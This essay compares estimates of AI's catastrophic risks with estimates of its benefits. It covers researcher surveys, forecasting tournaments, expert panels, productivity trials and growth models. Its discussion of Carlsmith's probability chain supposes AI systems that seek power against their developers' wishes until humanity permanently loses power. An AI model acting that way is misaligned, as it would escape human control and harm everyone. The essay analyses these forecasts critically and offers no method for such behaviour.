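# Why AI's catastrophic risks are estimated more often and more carefully than its benefits, and whether it matters

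## What is being compared, and what would make an estimate rigorous?

People have estimated both the harm and the good that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do. The best-known estimates of harm are probabilities of human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median answer for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5%.

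The best-known account of AI's benefits is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

A survey's percentage for catastrophe looks more careful than an essayist's prediction of benefits, and some critics complain that the whole subject is lopsided in this way. One of them is Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to start the study of catastrophe and who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, as Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) recount in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to those who would halt AI because of its dangers alone, and writes that "sound policy analysis must weigh potential benefits alongside the risks". He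 argues that doing without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and such an AI might prevent many of those deaths. On this view, the probability that AI causes a disaster cannot by itself show whether building superintelligence is better than doing without it.

The arithmetic behind this is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of losing 1,000 units of whatever people care about and a 95% chance of gaining 20. Its expected value is −50 + 19 = −31, so it is a bad bet. If the gain is 100 instead of 20, the expected value is −50 + 95 = +45 and the bet is good. Someone who knows only the 5% chance of the loss, and not the size of the gain, can't tell whether the bet is good. Much of the later argument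 depends on one exception, which is that the size of the gain hardly matters if the loss is so large that no plausible gain could make up for it. People who count every future generation among the victims of extinction often reason this way, but Bostrom's paper counts only people alive now.

Some supporters of AI safety work make a looser version of the complaint, which is about stories. Films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* and recent books such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* show AI as a disaster, while compelling pictures of a future in which AI goes well are largely absent. These critics still want the warnings, but they worry that a public that hears nothing else will either stop listening or demand rules so strict that they block useful AI along with the dangerous kind. They also think talented people will join a field more readily if it offers something to build.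 They may be right, but more hopeful stories would not provide the missing estimates of AI's benefits, such as how many diseases it can be expected to cure.

The survey also fits the complaint less well than it first seems to, because it includes a matching estimate for good outcomes. In the same question that produced the 5%, the median respondent gave 10% to the "extremely good" outcome, with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example. That figure has received less public attention. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, for instance, is about the extinction question, and relays the objection that speculative scenarios distract from harms AI already does, such as discrimination. Grace and colleagues did examine bad outcomes more closely. They followed up "extremely bad" with three more specific questions about extinction and asked how much concern eleven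 troubling scenarios deserved, but did not probe "extremely good" in the same way. All these answers are three years old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods mentions a further round in 2024, whose results were still to come in October 2025.

### Terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. P(doom) informally means a person's probability that AI will cause one, but people who state a p(doom) often mean different things by it. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general, and the time span varies too. It lists estimates from named people, ranging from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It lists Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural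 networks, at 10–20%, while a similar list in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) has him at 50%.

Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A benefit estimate is a figure for the good that AI does or would do, in money, lives, years of life or some other stated unit.

Any benefit is a difference from a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI system or policy. If a drug that AI helped to find would have reached patients two years later anyway, the benefit is two years of earlier treatment, not the drug's whole value. Estimates of harm also need a counterfactual, but people seldom state the one for extinction because most assume humanity would otherwise have survived for a long time.

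Expert elicitation means asking selected people for probabilities or quantities by a set procedure. In the Delphi method, for example, experts answer, see how the rest of the group answered, and then answer again. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. "Catastrophic" here starts at levels such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of an existential catastrophe, so these estimates aren't directly comparable to a 5% chance of extinction over an unlimited future. Elicitation works for gains too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists forecast economic growth.

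### Five tests of rigour

An estimate can use numbers and experts without being rigorous. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox graded methods for quantifying threats to human survival, partly by how well each uses the little evidence available and handles uncertainty. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want a forecaster to have past cases to generalise from, a dependable theory, or at least a record of good forecasts on similar questions. Combining these criteria and extending them to benefits gives roughly five tests.

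1. The quantity has a precise definition. "More than a million deaths by 2030" passes, because two strangers could agree afterwards on whether it had happened. "Doom" does not.
2. The estimate comes from a stated model, so that a critic can find the step to attack. *Miracle or Myth*, an OECD paper on AI and productivity, starts from measured gains on particular tasks, allows for how much of each industry AI can affect and how fast firms will adopt it, and adds up the effects with a model of how industries supply one another.
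3. The inputs come from data. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor accept a probability of catastrophe for asteroids and reject one for AI.
4. The range is honest, meaning wide enough to cover what the estimator doesn't know. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the danger that research on altered influenza viruses starts a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, and they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, so a narrow range around either would have been misleading.
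5. Somebody can later check the outcome. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over a decade that run from 0.1% to 30%. By 2035 it will be plain that many of them were wrong.

Estimates of extinction risk are hard to put to the last test. If extinction happens, nobody is left to check them, and if it doesn't, survival is also what a forecaster who said 5% thought most likely. Narayanan and Kapoor give this as one of several reasons to keep such figures out of policy. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that people who state probabilities about AI progress can at least build a track record on the questions that do get settled. That record is a partial check, because it shows who forecasts AI progress well, but whether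 the same skill carries over to extinction is the point in dispute.

A number can fail all five tests, or come very close. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI language models one of the extinction questions from the researcher survey. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. For the 1,321 human researchers who answered the same question, that range was 0% to 70%. The question has no end date and leaves respondents to decide what is as bad as extinction. The models' answers were not based on calculations or measurements, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Each model gave a 90% interval, which looks like an attempt at an honest range. But the close agreement between models probably comes from similar training, and Kauk warns that it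 may suggest a consensus that human experts do not have. The answers are also as hard to check as any other extinction forecast.

An essay, however, can pass some of these tests. Amodei defines the "powerful AI" his prediction depends on, down to the number of copies (millions) and their working speed (10 to 100 times a human's). He lists what would slow such a system down, including the time that cells and animals take to grow and the shortage of good data, and he gives a range. He falls short mainly on the third test. He calls the contents of the essay guesses, and a key input is his own judgment, as a former biologist, that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. His prediction is easier to check than an extinction forecast. Ten years after such an AI appeared, anyone could see which diseases were left, but they would still have to estimate how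 far human biologists would have got on their own, which nobody can observe.

### Three separate claims

The complaint about imbalance usually combines three claims: risk estimates are more numerous than benefit estimates, they are more careful, and the difference biases decisions. Each could be true without the others. A thousand p(doom) figures given without any reasoning would make risk estimates more numerous but no more careful. A careless percentage that people remember might change more than careful work that governments ignore. Finding out whether decisions suffer requires studying how people choose and what governments write into their laws, because counting and grading estimates can't show it.

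People who work on risk do not claim to estimate it with great care. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which combines experts' estimates and their uncertainty in an explicit model, calls attempts to quantify AI risk "still nascent". Beard and colleagues found that researchers on existential risk often kept citing poorly made estimates when better ones existed. On the benefits side, the OECD paper would do well on most of the five tests. Its main result is that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. But that is a modest gain from AI much like today's, so it has little bearing on whether anyone has estimated the benefits of transformative AI with the same care.

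The claim that risks are estimated more often than benefits should be the easiest to settle, by counting estimates, but there seems to be no published count that covers both. The closest for risk is a review by Beard and colleagues, who collected 67 quantified claims across 13 kinds of hazard, one of which is AI. Michael Aird's *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020) gathers such figures in a public spreadsheet. Jehn and colleagues found 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk, with AI the most prominent topic, but a document can mention these risks without estimating them. Some of the documents were not about the subject, and Jehn and colleagues kept 1,105 for their review.

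The counts of benefit estimates are just as incomplete. Coupé and Wu (2025) pooled 45 papers in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* and estimated an average productivity gain of 17% from generative AI tools. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) includes 16 estimates from 14 studies for programming alone. Cunningham (2025) tabulates growth forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. The earliest is a Goldman Sachs forecast from March 2023 of an extra 1.5% a year.

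The 67 and the 45 count different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether risks or benefits are estimated more often. The answer depends on which estimates are compared. A study of how much faster programmers work with an AI assistant should be compared with a study of a present harm, such as bias in hiring. A p(doom) should be compared with an estimate of what transformative AI would be worth if it went well. If the count includes every number anyone has attached to AI's benefits, there may well be more estimates of benefits than of risks. If it includes only estimates about transformative AI, there are probably more of risks, but this is an impression, because no one has done the count.

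## How are estimates of AI catastrophe made, and how far can they be trusted?

In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) posted on X that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. This was a personal opinion, which CBS News reported under the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such numbers "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk quotes this estimate's ten-year span correctly but then wrongly gives the deadline as 2030.

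Researchers have tried to improve on personal opinion by surveying large numbers of AI scientists, running tournaments in which forecasters argue with one another, and breaking catastrophe down into steps whose probabilities they multiply. Nearly all of these methods still start from somebody's judgment, so their value depends on how much they add to it.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers belongs to a series that the research group AI Impacts began in 2016. About 15% of the researchers it invited took part. This could skew the results if people who worry about AI, or are excited by it, were more likely to answer, and there is no way to tell from the answers alone. AI Impacts has experimented with paying respondents different amounts to get more people to take part, and it tests its questions on people who think aloud as they answer.

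The survey worded its extinction question differently for different groups. One group gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another gave a median of 10% that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the answers. Grace and colleagues report that the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

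For the question with the 5% median, the mean was 16.2%, because some respondents gave very high figures. Anyone who uses the survey in an expected-value calculation has to choose between the two, and using the mean roughly triples the estimated risk.

Estimates can vary widely between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard who were asked a version of the same question before the event began. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the audience having chosen to attend, the slightly different wording, or two more years of AI progress.

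Grace and colleagues warn that experts in a subject often forecast it badly, and that their own respondents show signs of this. Newer surveys have also asked researchers about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is evidence of how worried they are, but it can't be converted into a probability, because one researcher might want a pause at a 1% risk and another only at 30%.

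### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in late 2022, took months, while a survey takes a researcher a few minutes. The tournament's 169 participants forecast a range of threats to humanity, wrote down their reasons, and could earn money by persuading one another. The AI experts' median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

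The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate forecasters, so it rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The method assumes that people who work harder get closer to the truth, so the best way to predict other careful forecasters is to look for the truth oneself. It has worked about as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. It is less reliable on extinction, because if extra effort brings nobody closer to the truth, the easiest way to match the others is to repeat a figure that everyone already knows.

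The months of argument changed few minds. The institute followed up with a smaller study of people who were worried about AI and people who were not. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the two groups' estimates as 25% and 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The worried group found it persuasive that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones extinct. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to come slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Because the groups disagree about what kind of argument to trust, new facts about AI will not easily settle their disagreement.

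The institute also found that a question's format can outweigh every other influence on the answer, a result described in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a post by the blogger titotal. When 912 college graduates answered in percentages, their median for extinction by AI before 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1-in-X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the pull that a number or scale already in mind has on a guess. Percentages may pull answers up as much as the rare-event examples pull them down, so the test doesn't show which median is closer to the truth. The respondents were members of the public, and experts' answers may depend less on the format.

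The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys experts about AI progress repeatedly over several years. Its early results also had a problem with wording. The institute's report presented experts as giving a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the survey had instead asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had matched each scenario. An expert who was certain that the rapid scenario wouldn't happen could still answer 23%, if they expected that share of the panel to say it had. According to a later comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed the report to match the question. The episode concerned AI progress, not extinction, but it shows that even a carefully run panel can publish a probability that its experts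 didn't give.

### Chains of probabilities

Surveys and tournaments collect people's final estimates, while a chain of probabilities also shows how someone reached theirs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the best-known example in 2021, about AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. It has six steps, and each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

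| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts with advanced skills | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Building it with safe aims is much harder than building a version with unsafe aims that still looks attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
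| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to about 10%. The chain lets critics replace the figure for any step they reject and see how the total changes. But the six inputs are still one person's judgments, and people disagree widely about several of them.

That disagreement has a surprising effect on the total, which a small invented example makes clear. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps. Each has a probability of either 90% or 10%, and nobody knows which. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. But there are eight equally likely combinations of high and low:

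| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The average across the eight cases is still 12.5%, but the risk is 8.1% or less in seven of them and far higher in the eighth. A single unlikely step makes the whole chain unlikely, however likely the other steps are, because no probability can exceed 100%.

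A health economist applied this reasoning to Carlsmith's model in 2022, in an entry for a prize contest. The economist asked 42 readers of online forums about AI risk for their probabilities, then built 5,000 chains by drawing one reader's answer at random for each step. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7%, but about half of the simulated chains came out below 3%, and around one in twenty came out at 50% or more. The economist's best single estimate was 1.6%, the geometric mean of odds. This is calculated by converting each of the n probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds together and taking the nth root. It gives low values far more influence than the ordinary average. In the three-step example, it gives about 3%, compared with 12.5% for the ordinary average.

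The ordinary average is the right figure for a bet, though it misleads anyone who reads it as a description of the most likely situation. Someone who has to act without knowing which of the eight combinations is real faces a 12.5% chance of catastrophe, and would be wrong to plan for 3%. So the 1.6% can't replace the 18.7% in an expected-value calculation unless there is a separate reason to trust the readers who gave low answers.

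Both figures also assume that the steps are unrelated, which the economist acknowledged as a weakness. If one hidden fact, such as how hard AI is to control, made all three steps in the example strong or all three weak, the average would be 36.5%, nearly three times as high. titotal gives a real example of this mistake. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages, but a candidate who survives the early stages is probably strong enough to survive the later ones.

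### Expert panels and insurers

Two more recent projects concern smaller disasters than extinction. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives further detail on the panel of 272 experts and their 24 risks. For each risk, the experts assigned probabilities to five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are and one in which they take practical and affordable precautions. Even with precautions, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

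Comparing two futures is an improvement on p(doom), which usually doesn't specify what people will do about the danger. A 5% p(doom) might mean that AI is fairly safe, or that it is very dangerous but people will probably deal with it in time, and these two situations require different policies.

The panel's answers also imply a prediction that anyone can check. The experts judged that, without extra precautions, 18 of the risks each have at least a 10% chance of turning catastrophic by 2030. If they are right, about two of those risks should do so. One event could count towards several risks, since an AI-assisted attack might involve both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The $100 billion threshold is also fairly low, since Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that. People will still be able to argue in 2030 about whether other parts of the definition, such as the collapse of democratic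 norms, have been met.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that nobody can list all the catastrophes AI might cause. It borrows a method from the United States' terrorism insurance programme, which sends insurers a detailed story about an attack that has never happened and has them estimate their losses. In one story, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, with the street corner, the hour and the wind all specified. The paper proposes that one team write similar stories about AI, such as one in which a terrorist uses a chemistry model to make a nerve agent, and that a separate group of underwriters estimate each story's probability and cost. The first team would then publish the results and repeat the process with new stories.

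The mathematics comes from insurance. If N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, and Zᵢ is the loss from each one, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

The simplest version assumes that disasters happen at random, at a steady average rate. The expected loss over a period is that rate multiplied by the length of the period and the average loss per disaster. To use invented numbers, a kind of disaster that happens once every 50 years on average and costs $20 billion has an expected cost of $400 million a year.

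The insurance precedent supports only half of this plan, because the terrorism exercise estimates what an attack would cost, not how likely it is. Detail makes the cost easier to estimate but the probability harder to use, since a bomb at one street corner at one hour has almost no chance of happening, and somebody still has to add up the probabilities of all the similar attacks. Underwriters also have no more past cases of AI catastrophe to work from than anyone else.

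### The case against using these probabilities

The lack of past cases is central to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

One way to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe is to generalise from similar events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

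Another way to estimate a probability is to derive it from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of forecasts that assume a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, we could not infer from it whether people could control the system.

The remaining method is personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation that anybody might produce, and few used a quantitative model. Superforecasters have methods for combining evidence and avoiding bias, but those methods don't work without evidence.

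Forecasters could still cite a good record as a reason to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. F always reports an event's true probability. G does the same, except that it reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how long it would take to tell from the scores that F is the better forecaster.

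The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. G is wrong about only one event in 100, and never by more than one percentage point. If the true probability is 0.2%, for example, G's error adds (0.01 − 0.002)² = 0.000064 to its expected score for that event. Over all events, the expected gap between F and G is about 0.0000003 per forecast. Luck moves a single score by around 0.3, a million times as much. The effect of luck on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting the gap takes about a million squared, or a trillion, forecasts. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, penalizes G more heavily, but detecting the gap still takes around 100 million forecasts.

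The argument is correct, but the trillion depends on a set-up in which F and G forecast different events and the judge sees only their overall scores. A judge who looked only at the events G put at 1% would do far better. If each event's true chance were one in a million, almost certainly none of 300 such events would happen, whereas if it were 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance that none did. The real obstacle is again the lack of past cases, because the judge would need 300 settled questions that resemble human extinction.

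Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also makes it safer for an unsure forecaster to give a high estimate, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens, but almost none to someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive.

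They argue that a government must give people reasons they can examine when it restricts their freedom, and that a guess doesn't meet this standard. They would let companies use these forecasts privately, but want governments to choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. They don't think restricting AI development is such a policy, and say it would probably increase the danger.

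Their own objection also applies to that last claim. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to know that restrictions would raise it. The Metaculus employee who replied to them asked by how much restrictions would do so. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one, and people interpret such words very differently. The reply also gives an example of forecasters handling an unusual event, Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In December 2021 the Metaculus community put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. This rose to 45% by late January and about 70% by 11 February, while some newspapers were still writing that there would be no invasion.

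The example shows that numbers can be useful without a theory behind them, because they let people see a judgment change as evidence arrives. But it isn't evidence that the same people can forecast extinction, since wars have happened often, troops were visibly gathering, and the question was settled within months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the wider complaint by arguing that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict others. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks AI developers are endangering everyone else would put the burden on the developers.

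### How forecasters have done on nearer questions

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where a track record can be informative. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines one such record. The forecasters were unusually worried about AI, and three quarters of them gave a more than 10% chance that human-level AI leads to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research and development were mostly accurate.

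Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also predicted near-term developments in AI, and some of those predictions can now be checked. They were asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the AI experts' was 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's published results. AI companies announced gold-medal-level results in July 2025, about ten years before the superforecasters' date and five before the experts'. Across the tournament's scored AI questions, the superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did.

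In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who gave weight to the tournament's figures should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', since forecasting specialists usually beat subject specialists. The tournament's results on shorter-term questions weaken that advice on AI. But they do little to support the experts' 3%, because predicting how fast AI advances is only part of predicting how dangerous it will be. In Carlsmith's chain, speed matters mostly in the first step. Raising that step from 65% to 100%, with the others unchanged, raises the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', so most of the gap must come from other disagreements, such as how hard AI is to control.

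### Expressing uncertainty without a single probability

Lohn proposes separating what an expert knows from what they don't know, instead of combining both in one number. Suppose someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, they might estimate the chance of rolling a star as 1/3. But the person knows only that at least one of the six sides has a star and at most four do. In evidence theory, a branch of mathematics, 1/6 is the Belief in a star and 4/6 is its Plausibility. The gap between them is the person's ignorance, and it shrinks as they see more sides.

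An expert assessing AI risk would divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the ordinary probability is C/(C + N). A probability of 25% can represent very different states of mind. An expert with C = 25%, N = 75% and I = 0% claims to understand the matter fully. An expert with C = 0.1%, N = 0.3% and I = 99.6% knows almost nothing, and has slightly more evidence against catastrophe than for it.

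Lohn uses this to show that the worried group (25%) and the sceptics (0.1%) might agree on more than they appear to. Both could have a Belief of 0.05%. The sceptics would reach 0.1% if they saw strong evidence against catastrophe (N = 49.95%), and the worried group would reach 25% if they saw hardly any (N = 0.15%). They would then disagree about the strength of the evidence against catastrophe, not the evidence for it. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked either group the extra questions. Given the groups' arguments, Lohn thinks they probably did differ in Belief too.

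Combining experts' estimates is a problem for the method. Suppose two experts have Beliefs in catastrophe of 15% and 20%. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If both assign the rest to no catastrophe, it falls to 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn admits that the rules can give strange results, that people have less practice with these quantities than with probabilities, and that the numbers are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. The practical advice is that policymakers should keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against it. The answers might not reassure them, because with so much ignorance the Plausibility of catastrophe could be alarmingly high.

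### How the estimates do on the five tests

| Estimate | Precise definition | Stated model | Inputs from data | Honest range | Can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 researcher survey | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| 2022 tournament | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Carlsmith's chain | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Early steps only |
| MIT panel | Partly | No | No | Partly | Mostly, in 2030 |

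None of the four sources gets its main inputs from data. The marks for honest ranges are generous, because the survey and the tournament show how much people disagree, not how unsure each person is, and everyone could agree on 5% and be wrong. The tournament has the clearest question, and participants had to give reasons, but they didn't have to give a model. Carlsmith has the only explicit model of the four, but its inputs come from one person. The MIT panel's forecasts are the easiest to check, mostly because they concern disasters that people would survive.

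Researchers have put their care into collecting opinions and combining them. The results make it hard to claim that only a few eccentrics think AI could cause extinction. But they can't support an argument that depends on whether the risk is 0.4%, 3% or 16%, because changing the forecasters, the wording or the kind of average can move the estimate from one of these figures to another.

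## Which benefits of today's AI have been measured?

Economists can give an AI tool to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results, which nobody can do with an AI catastrophe. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that randomised trials, natural experiments and large surveys of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) now cover customer support, software development, legal analysis, writing and education. Economists use the results to estimate what AI will add to a country's output. They also use surveys to estimate the monetary value of tools that most people use for free.

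### Trials at work and in medicine

In one of the earliest trials, in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release, and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time, and graders scored their work 18% higher. The tasks took about half an hour and needed no knowledge of a particular employer or customer, so the trial didn't measure how much ChatGPT would speed up a whole job.

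Arnon (2025) lists seven such studies in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. The gains range from around 10% to 55% and average about 25%. That average combines different quantities, since one study measured how quickly programmers finished a JavaScript task (56% faster) and another measured how many tasks customer-service agents completed (14% more). Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that the writing and customer-service studies covered limited tasks over short periods. They don't show whether workers lose skills in the long run, or whether workers, firms or customers get the gains.

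In medicine, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly divided about 106,000 women attending breast-cancer screening into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual. In the other, an AI system scored each scan for risk, and one radiologist read all but the riskiest scans. Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The trial did not measure deaths, and some of the extra tumours might never have harmed anyone. A follow-up in 2026 found 12% fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the AI group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

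### From single tasks to a whole economy

Most estimates of what AI will do for a whole economy combine trial results with guesses about how widely people will use it. The best-known is by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, calculates the gain in total factor productivity by multiplying four numbers:

gain = share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × labour cost saved per task × labour's share of costs

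The formula comes from Hulten's theorem. If something that makes up a small share of all costs gets cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by roughly the percentage saving multiplied by that share. For example, if bookkeeping made up 2% of all costs and became 10% cheaper, the economy could produce everything it does now for 0.2% less.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs that Acemoglu used. AI could do tasks worth 20% of GDP, but only 23% of those would be profitable to automate, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. On those tasks AI saves 27% of the labour cost, which is the average of Noy and Zhang's 40% and the 14% from customer service. Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of the affected work, and his formula includes no savings on the rest, such as buildings and equipment.

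0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

After ten years, productivity is therefore 0.66% higher than it would have been without AI, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

A critic can challenge each input separately. The 23%, for example, comes from a study of where computer vision systems, which inspect images, would cost less than workers. A firm usually has to build such a system for its own purposes but can use a chatbot on the first day, so 23% may be too low for chatbots.

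Arnon questions Acemoglu's estimate of 20% of GDP, which depends on how he interpreted the scores in an earlier study. That study sorted tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do, and scored the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In the middle group, AI could do between 50% and 90% of the work. Acemoglu counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half, and he left the middle group out because he took its score of 0.5 to mean exactly half. Arnon includes that group, gives more weight to the next one up, and arrives at 40% of GDP.

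Other economists have used much the same formula with higher inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published their version in 2024. Anton Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios in 2026, and the table shows the lowest and the highest. Korinek and colleagues state their savings as logarithms, which are converted here to percentages.

| Estimate | Tasks AI can do | Share of those automated | Saving per task | Productivity gain |
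|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% over ten years |
| Arnon | 40% | 23% | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% over ten years |
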